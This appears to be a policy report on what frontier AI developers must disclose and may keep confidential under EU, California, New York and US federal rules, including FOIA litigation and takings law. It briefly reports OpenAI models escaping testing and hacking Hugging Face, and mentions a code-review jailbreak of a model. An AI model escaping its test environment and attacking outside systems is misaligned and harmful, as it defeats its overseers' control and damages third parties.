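The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic had earlier offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. ENISA's tests do not appear to be a formal evaluation under Article 92, and no such evaluation had come to light by early December. So the Commission has not yet publicly used its power to demand weights or source code, and no one has seen how well the rules on logging and outside experts work in practice.

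### Giving secrets to a foreign authority

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the AI Office is a foreign authority to them. The Seoul pledge let them choose to share sensitive details only with their home governments. The AI Act removes that choice for any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Companies based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before offering a model. Help Net Security expected the enforcement powers to worsen an already tense relationship between the Commission and large American companies.

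Government access to source code was contentious while the EU was drafting the AI Act. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained internal Commission correspondence on the subject through a document request. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* reports that the Commission's trade department pressed for narrower access in the draft because of a digital trade agreement. Such agreements often restrict governments from demanding foreign companies' source code. The final Act still lets the Commission demand source code from developers of general-purpose models.

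Foreign companies also have reason to worry that the EU will share their information with other governments. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of protection. An American company's test results could therefore reach regulators in a third country, and a Chinese company's could reach American regulators. Such exchanges must be necessary and must respect trade agreements, but Article 78 gives the company no right to advance warning or to object. The Commission must sometimes consult a national authority before disclosing information that came from it, but has no such duty to consult the company. Giving companies advance notice, except in emergencies, would address much of this concern without preventing regulators from cooperating.

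The EU's legal answer to these worries is that its secrecy rules protect foreign and European companies equally. Virkkunen has also made a political case for trusting Europe. After the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds in June 2026, she said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). That dispute was over access to the models, not regulators' files, but a company deciding whether to trust the AI Office with its secrets has to make a similar judgement about Europe.

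The EU's secrecy rules are a fairly convincing protection against deliberate disclosure to competitors, but a less convincing one against espionage, because they cannot stop a skilled intruder. Anthropic and OpenAI let ENISA test their models, which suggests they consider the risk tolerable, at least for tests that do not require handing over the weights. They may also have preferred to cooperate before the Commission could compel them.

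The June order also exposed a conflict that the EU's rules do not resolve. If the US government forbade a developer to give foreigners access to a model while the Commission demanded access under Article 92, the developer would have to disobey one of them. Article 92 makes no exception for a company whose home government forbids access. The company could withdraw the model from the EU, but the Commission might still want to investigate what the model did while Europeans were using it.

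## What may companies keep from the public under state law?

Since the Commerce Department's reporting scheme ended in January 2025, states have passed the main American laws that require frontier developers to disclose safety information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later, in a version that closely follows California's. Both use the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order, but neither requires a company to notify anyone before starting a training run. Companies can therefore keep a run's dates, compute total and training methods to themselves.

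Under the text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. This settles a counting question that Commerce had left open. The heaviest duties fall on *large frontier developers*, companies that have trained or begun to train a model above the threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

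| Information | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Report on each released model | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Unredacted originals | Company keeps them for five years | Company keeps them for five years |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | State, in confidence | State, in confidence |
| Critical safety incidents | State, within 15 days | State, within 72 hours |
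| Owners and contact people | Company | State, which publishes a list of companies |
| Dates, compute and methods of a run | Company | Company |

### What companies must publish

In California, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it manages *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, uses outside testers, protects unreleased weights from theft and handles risks from internal use. A company that materially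 changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The company must also publish a *transparency report* by the time it releases a new model. Any frontier developer must state the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Neither document has to include the model's size, design or compute. A separate California law, AB 2013, deals with training data.

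The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) covers the same ten topics but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, whereas a company in California describes how it "approaches" them. New York's attorney general could use that wording against a company that published only general statements.

The redaction rules are nearly identical. A company may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". That qualification lets a company keep its explanation very short whenever a fuller one would hint at the secret.

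Personal privacy is not a separate ground for redaction. An earlier New York State Senate bill would have allowed redactions to protect employees or customers, but the final law does not mention them. The omission matters little for staff names, because a company can write the whole framework without naming anyone.

### Leaving things out instead of redacting them

Companies write these documents themselves, so they can often leave a subject out instead of redacting it. SB 53 does not require companies to publish their training methods, so SpaceXAI could announce Grok 4.6 without describing its improved optimizer and training recipe, and without marking or justifying a redaction.

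The same freedom applies to safety practices. Anthropic uses one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate voluntary policy, which may go beyond what the law requires. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company has reason to make modest promises there and put its more ambitious ones elsewhere. Stricter redaction rules would not change this, since they apply only to what a company has chosen to write.

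### What the state receives in confidence

Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default. These summaries are the closest SB 53 comes to early monitoring, because they can reach the state before the public knows a model exists.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 10 January, lets its engineers use it from 20 January, and assesses the risks in February. It sends its quarterly summary on 31 March and releases the model on 1 June, so the state gets two months' private notice. But the company may choose another "reasonable" schedule if it tells the Office in writing. If it reported every six months, the summary would arrive on 30 June, after the release. New York closes this gap by allowing another schedule only if its regulator, a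 new office in the Department of Financial Services, agrees.

Even a summary submitted promptly may not give officials much time to prepare. SB 53 does not require the summary to name the model or give its expected release date, and a company could cover several models in one document. A company can also leave out a model that is still in training and that nobody is using. The summaries address the worry about powerful models inside companies better than the need to schedule testers.

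Companies must also report *critical safety incidents*, but the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it meets the test for catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it materially increases that risk. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply. The law therefore allowed OpenAI to keep the incident to itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state that August to strengthen it.

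Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits. In SB 53, the legislature cited public safety and the need to avoid compromising the response to an incident. It did not cite trade secrets, although the exemption protects them too.

New York's exemption appears to cite the wrong section. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) puts the duty to send internal-use summaries in section 1422, but the exemption refers to assessments under section 1421. California's version of the duty is in its transparency section, so New York's drafters may have copied California's reference and then moved the duty. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a journalist's lawyer could fairly raise the mismatch.

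California also restricts sharing within government more tightly than New York does. Only staff with a "specific need to know" may read the internal-use summaries. The Office and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security. The provision that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries. New York lets its office send both kinds of document to other government bodies, and the office may consider the risks but does not have to. California law therefore gives a company with an unreleased model better protection.

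Only New York collects information about owners. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held developer to name everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the past five years. The developer must also name three contacts. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, but not their contacts. The exemption for incident reports and summaries does not cover these statements, so an investor who wanted privacy would have to rely on the general exceptions in New York's public-records law.

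### Hattingh's objections to the bills

Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, criticised the redaction rules before either state had settled its final text. His *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) examined bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. He accepted that the law should protect AI companies' valuable secrets, but thought these bills protected them far too much.

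Hattingh's first objection is that the legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover much of what an AI company knows. His examples include research ideas, system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability could qualify, and if the capability is dangerous, that fact might be exactly what the public needs to know.

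A company can also claim a trade secret when it has only a weak argument for one. Usually nobody finds out whether information qualifies until the parties litigate it. Until then, Hattingh points out, companies have an incentive to treat every possible secret as a real one, and the bills in effect treated those claims as valid by default. The duty to justify each redaction does little to discourage this, because the bills did not define a sufficient justification.

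The hardest cases are those in which the trade secret claim is valid. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient new safety test, which a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the entire procedure, and outside experts could not then judge whether the test worked. Checking claims more carefully would not help, because the information really is a trade secret.

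He proposed two changes. One was a *public-interest exception*, under which a company could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The company could still redact it for public safety, cybersecurity or national security. The other was a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The company sends its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general.
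2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the company can defend itself or suggest another way to disclose the information.
4. The company publishes the revised document.

Laws covering other industries limit trade secret claims. Federal law on hazardous chemicals allows officials to challenge these claims and members of the public to petition them to do so. California's Public Resources Code denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data. Hattingh considered the public-interest exception the more important change, partly because companies that grow used to secrecy may later claim it as a constitutional property right.

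### What the legislatures adopted

Neither state adopted the public-interest exception or created a procedure for contesting redactions. The final laws do require redactions to be "necessary", and a court could review whether they were. If a company redacted too much, the attorney general could sue it for failing to publish a compliant document. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a seventieth of Heim and Koessler's estimate for the computing cost of a 10^26 run. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with a valuable secret might well prefer to redact it and risk the fine.

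The Attorney General would also need a reason to suspect the company, and SB 53 does not require the company to send the unredacted original to the state. California's Attorney General can subpoena documents, but a subpoena is more useful once officials know what they are looking for. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance and for leaving enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers may be the most promising of these. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not stop employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting violations to the Attorney General, so a safety engineer could reveal that a redaction had hidden a danger.

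Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They describe a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while the state gains the power to check their claims. They also say California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. For redactions, though, the current law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims.

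New York moved further from Hattingh's proposals as it finalized its law. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that text with the California model. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

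The earlier Senate bill would also have required a company to send the state a redacted safety protocol before it began training a model that would make it a large developer for the first time. This requirement was close to a training notification, but the final law dropped it too.

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first law in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits start in 2028. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains that a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, send the redacted copy to the state, and keep the original. An auditor who compared a company's practices with its public framework might notice an unjustified redaction. Hattingh doubted that auditors would do this well when the developer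 chooses them and redactions are a small part of their work.

### Should companies have this much freedom?

Developers have a reasonable case for broad redaction. Publication is irreversible, but a company that has withheld too much can release the original later, so officials who are unsure about a claim have reason to favour secrecy. A state also cannot limit publication to its own residents. If California accepted a redaction and New York rejected it, competitors everywhere could read the New York version, and the least protective state would decide for the whole country. Finally, a company that expected to lose control of a new safety test might invest less in inventing one, or describe it so vaguely that there was nothing to redact.

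The industry group CCIA made a broader version of this argument when it compared the California and New York bills. It noted that both let companies redact trade secrets and security information, and it urged legislators to write workable rules that would not drive innovation elsewhere.

These points weigh heavily against forcing companies to publish, but much less against letting the state see what they removed. A confidential copy for the attorney general would help competitors only if it leaked, and officials could lower that risk by reading the most sensitive passages at the company's offices. Of Hattingh's two proposals, the procedure for contesting redactions therefore seems the better one to adopt first, although he ranked it second. It would expose weak claims without settling in advance how much a real trade secret should count against public safety. Its main drawback is that attorneys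 general would need staff who understand how companies test AI models.

New York could take a first step without a new law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the new office consider further reporting rules, including one that would require companies to send it their frameworks. The section does not specify whether the office could demand unredacted copies, and the public-records exemption for incident reports and internal-use summaries would not cover them. To keep those copies from competitors, the office would have to rely on the general trade secret exception in New York's public-records law, and might have to defend each refusal in court.

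## What does the 2026 US review framework keep confidential?

While states were deciding what frontier developers must publish, the federal government arranged to examine new models in private. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and by 1 August officials had finished the voluntary review framework it called for. The order provides for access to models, but it does not restore the training-run reporting required by Biden's order or make companies disclose when a run begins or how much compute it uses. The government has refused to publish the framework, including the rules meant to protect companies' secrets.

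### What the order offers companies

The 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register, directs officials to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities and sets the level at which it becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models reach that level. The order sets no compute threshold, so a company cannot calculate whether its next model will qualify.

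The second is to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the *trusted partners* that receive it next. These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get a model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before the planned release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than that. An earlier draft asked for access at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios.

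Suppose a company trains a model from 1 March to 30 March, refines it during the spring, and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 July. The government's access could start on 1 June, 92 days after the run began. Under Commerce's abandoned 2024 proposal, a company that had already planned the run would have had to notify officials by 15 January, 45 days before it began. The new order lets a company approach the government sooner, but Axios reported that officials at a White House meeting on 4 August encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Submitting late spares companies from exposing early versions, but it gives the government much less time to prepare.

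The order makes this access conditional on "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The list covers most of what a company would ask for. Insider-risk requirements guard against officials who might steal or leak a model. Limits on use could stop officials from using what they learn for other purposes, which section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act does little to prevent. However, the order leaves the content of each requirement to the framework.

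The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked could not sue for a breach of the order. It would have to rely on any agreement it had signed and on general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act, which only prosecutors can enforce.

Model access may also lead developers to disclose information similar to that in a detailed report. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that participants may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. It warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

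### What is known about the framework

People briefed on the framework described parts of it to Axios. It applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Models with downloadable weights are exempt, although the Daily Signal reported that officials were considering adding them.

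During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's employees have only limited access. The logs would help detect theft. The European Commission, by contrast, can make a company switch off some logging during an evaluation. Limiting employees' access would also reduce internal use of an unreleased model, but only for a month, and engineers would probably have been using it for some time already. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in each review, so more people handle a company's secrets than if a single office did the work.

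### How voluntary is it?

The order bars officials from using its section on frontier models to require a licence. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security used a different power to take two models off the market.

On 12 June the Bureau ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit group later filed in a lawsuit over the framework. The company disabled both models for everyone. Blocking only foreign nationals would have required it to establish the citizenship of a vast number of users in that time.

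Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor flaws, all already known, that other public models could also find. The government has published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account.

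The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This law lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security considered the breadth of this one unprecedented. The Bureau first let a group of trusted partners, which it did not name, use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

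The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a limited preview "at their request" on 26 June and told the government which partners were taking part. The administration was to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July.

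Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI did receive a request rather than a legal order like Anthropic's, but the request came while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to agree. The information OpenAI had to share was also commercially sensitive, because a list of a new model's first customers would show competitors whom to approach.

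Both events happened before the framework existed, but they show why a company might hesitate to refuse a review. The order's ban on licensing restricts only what officials may do under that section and leaves Commerce's export powers intact, so a company that declined could still receive a letter like Anthropic's. Taking part doesn't guarantee protection from such a letter either, since Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks before launch to test Fable 5's safeguards.

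A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). De Mooy suspects developers have concluded that resisting would be worse for them than complying. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) goes further and calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. That seems a fair description of June, when officials decided who could use two companies' models. Whether it fits the framework will become clearer if a company declines a review and releases its model anyway.

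### Thirty records, all withheld

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The contents are unclassified, the official said, but that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the administration went through the framework with staff from selected companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Only companies that take part in the process will receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

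Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a software-vulnerability clearinghouse that the order also created. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks. The group sued on 1 September and, in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), asked the court to set a deadline of 30 September. It argued that new models were going through the review in the meantime and that rules released too late could not inform decisions about those models.

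The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September. Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and on 30 October ONCD replied for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, concluding that it could not release any record even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the reply.

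| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | FOIA exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about approved trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

No record on the index contains GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. The only record offered on legal authority is a draft that predates the signed order by nine days.

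### Four grounds for secrecy

*Exemption 1* protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That appears to conflict with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified, and with the order, which describes only the benchmarking as classified. Officials may have classified the framework later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request arrives, though under stricter conditions. If it was already classified on 4 August, the company staff who reviewed it should have had security clearances. However, an anonymous remark to reporters is weak evidence of a document's legal status, and a court would rely on the document's markings and the government's sworn explanation.

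For *Exemption 3*, the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as the statute that requires secrecy. The Act exempts from FOIA the cyber threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government under it. A framework that the government wrote itself does not obviously belong in either category, and neither does a list of customers. The government could argue that parts of the framework describe defensive measures, but it would still have to explain how a company shared them under the Act. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it, but expiry would make little difference here because the Act continues to protect information shared while it was in force.

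*Exemption 5* applies to memorandums and letters within or between agencies that a private party could not normally obtain in a lawsuit. The government invoked the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The draft executive order is a typical candidate because it is an early version that discusses advice from government lawyers. The framework is a harder case because the deliberation privilege protects the discussion that leads to a decision but generally not the final policy, and the administration had announced that the framework was complete. The government could reply that the framework is still changing. Forlini reported that companies had reviewed a "current draft" and that it was unclear whether the text was final.

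Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request, told the Daily Signal that final agency decisions like this are "textbook public records". He also argued that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege. That claim is too broad for ONCD, which is part of the Executive Office of the President and whose communications with the president's advisers may be privileged. But the White House has already shown the framework to people outside the government, which makes it harder to call an internal communication.

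The government cited Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, only for the 28 records on trusted partners. It said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. This is probably the strongest of its claims on those records, because companies commonly keep such lists private. One possible weakness is that the records are messages from the government to companies about its own decisions on whom to approve. A court would have to decide whether these decisions reveal what the companies submitted. There is little reason to withhold a partner's name if the partner has publicly announced its early access.

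The government therefore did not give commercial confidentiality as its reason for withholding the rules themselves. It did not cite Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, for the framework's text, though it could still try to add that exemption while the case is before the district court. The closest reason it gave was Exemption 3, since the 2015 Act protects information that comes from companies. On its current account, protecting the customer lists would justify withholding names in 46 pages of messages, but not the seven pages of rules.

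The law gives Protect Democracy some advantages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another FOIA case that judges usually consider the agency's decision afresh, read the exemptions narrowly, and require the agency to justify its refusal. But in practice, judges give considerable weight to the government's explanation when national security is at stake, so Exemption 1 may be the hardest claim to defeat. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the exemptions was known.

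### The security case for secret rules

Officials have said little in public to defend the secrecy. The Daily Signal reports two justifications: the framework concerns national security, and it is still evolving. The second justification is weak because agencies routinely publish rules and amend them later.

The security case for confidentiality is stronger. If a developer knew exactly which cyber tests the government used, it could train a model to score just below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could also learn which abilities worry American officials most. Publishing the names of trusted partners might help thieves, because each partner can use an unreleased model that may be very good at finding software flaws. A small utility is probably easier to break into than a frontier developer. De Mooy estimated in August that about 100 organisations had such access.

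These are good reasons to classify the tests and to withhold partners' names at least until the model's general release. They do not explain why the public cannot know how long a review can last, who can extend it, or how a company can challenge the result. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that he saw none to hide how the programme works.

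De Mooy points to a precedent in export controls. For decades, the government has published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that trigger its rules while keeping its methods of assessment classified. A similar public screen for AI would let a developer predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. She also proposes that the government publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If the government reviewed only three models in a year, competitors could probably use those figures to match each result to a company, although by then the models might already be on sale.

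Several senators also wanted a public explanation. In an August letter, they asked the administration for an unclassified response within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and called for Congress to put a public framework into law (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when it supported a government power to block unsafe releases as long as the process was statutory, transparent and fair.

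### Who gains from knowing the rules

Keeping the framework from the public also keeps it from some competitors of the companies that have seen it. On 9 September a coalition of more than two dozen groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, urged the president to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group often critical of business, to the libertarian Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some passages might have to stay confidential, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest AI companies could strengthen those companies' position and let them influence their own regulation. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes the same argument and notes that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview.

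The advantage of having read the framework is mostly practical. A company that knows the requirements can build 30 days into its schedule, prepare a secure environment and choose early customers whom officials are likely to approve. Otherwise, it may learn of them only when it is ready to launch. For now, this matters less to open-source developers, whose models are exempt, and to companies far behind the frontier, which the framework will probably not cover. It matters most to a company that keeps its models closed and is about to reach the frontier for the first time.

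Axios expected the framework to set the terms on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property that the order lists. A developer that has not seen those terms also cannot judge how well officials would protect its model, and may decide not to submit it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) found that people in the industry were worried about this. A voluntary scheme works only if companies trust it, so the government might learn more about new models if it published at least the terms that protect them. It could leave out details that would help a thief, such as where it stores models during a review.

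### A proposal to look at how companies build models

Even a well-run review under the order would tell officials little about how a company made its model. An October 2026 proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation would fill part of this gap by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models. The proposal came while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers, according to DiMolfetta.

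The proposal is closer than the framework to monitoring a training run, because it concerns the work that leads to a model. It also addresses the worry that companies are using powerful unreleased systems for their own research. The commercial risk would depend on how much detail the government demanded. If a company reported that AI agents had designed 40% of its experiments, a competitor who saw the figure would learn how far automation had gone. If the report also described how the company divided work among agents and checked their results, the competitor could copy the method. Officials could ask every company for a few standard figures and examine a company's methods, at its offices, only if its figures raised concern.

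A mandatory scheme would also need its own confidentiality rules. The protections listed in Executive Order 14409 apply when a company gives the government access to a covered model, but not to separate reports about the company's research. Exemption 4 would probably cover the methods described in those reports, but Congress could protect them more strongly by copying the criminal penalty in section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act and clearly limiting which agencies may read the reports.

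## Can a company refuse to disclose on constitutional grounds?

Confidentiality rules such as section 705(d) protect what a company has already reported, but a company might prefer not to report at all. In the United States, it could object under three amendments to the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment stops the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, the First limits its power to make people speak, and the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches. These objections are usually weak when a company has to tell officials something in confidence, and much stronger when it must tell the public or when officials publish its report.

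### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the Constitution. Monsanto could not sell a pesticide without registering it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and registration required research on the product's effects on health and the environment. Monsanto put the cost of its research at more than $23.6 million. It sued over a federal law that allowed the EPA to publish some of this data and to rely on it when a competitor applied to register a similar product.

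To decide whether a regulation takes property, courts generally weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), which are how much value the owner loses, the character of the government's action, and how far it upsets the owner's *reasonable investment-backed expectations*. The last factor decided Monsanto's case. It depends on what the company had good reason to expect when it handed over its data, and hoping for secrecy is not enough. Congress had changed the pesticide law twice, so the Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

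| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law told companies | Could later use or publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would not publish trade secrets or use them for competitors without permission | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The EPA could eventually use the data for competitors, and could publish health and safety findings | No |

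Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using the data. It had to seek compensation, first through arbitration under the pesticide law and then, if that fell short, by suing the United States for money. A takings claim against the federal government therefore usually entitles a company to payment rather than allowing it to refuse disclosure.

### The tobacco companies' victory

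Philip Morris and other cigarette makers did better against a state. A 1996 Massachusetts law required them to give the health department a list of each brand's ingredients, in descending order of quantity. The department could publish a list if it found that doing so could reduce public health risks. The companies already gave the federal government a combined list in confidence, but that list did not link ingredients to brands.

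In 2002 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck down the Massachusetts law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes it as the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys it completely and is therefore a *per se* taking, which courts find without weighing the three factors. The other would have limited the *per se* rule to land, but thought the law failed the *Penn Central* test. The ruling is therefore an unreliable guide to other cases, and it does not bind courts outside the First Circuit.

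The EPA had successfully argued that companies accepted disclosure in return for permission to sell, but Massachusetts could not rely on that argument. The Supreme Court later narrowed it in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. The Court treated registration of a dangerous pesticide as a special benefit, but not the ordinary right to sell produce. No American law requires a licence to sell a chatbot, so AI developers could argue that selling one is an ordinary right, like selling raisins.

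### A notification and a data summary compared

Suppose a company tells the Commerce Department in July that it will begin a training run of 10^26 operations on 1 September. Its competitors still do not know the date, so the secret keeps its value and a court would have little basis for finding a taking. If the department published the notice in August, the company would have a claim, but it might have lost only a few weeks of secrecy.

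The company's expectations would depend on the terms of the report. If the president used the national-defence exception in section 705(d) to release it, the government could argue that the company knew of the exception when it reported, just as Monsanto knew after 1978 that its data could be disclosed. The company could reply that Monsanto got a registration in return for its data, while companies that answered Commerce's mandatory survey got nothing. The company's argument seems stronger where the information is valuable, though the remedy would probably still be money.

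Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to a court ruling excerpted in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, and when the developer first used it. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets.

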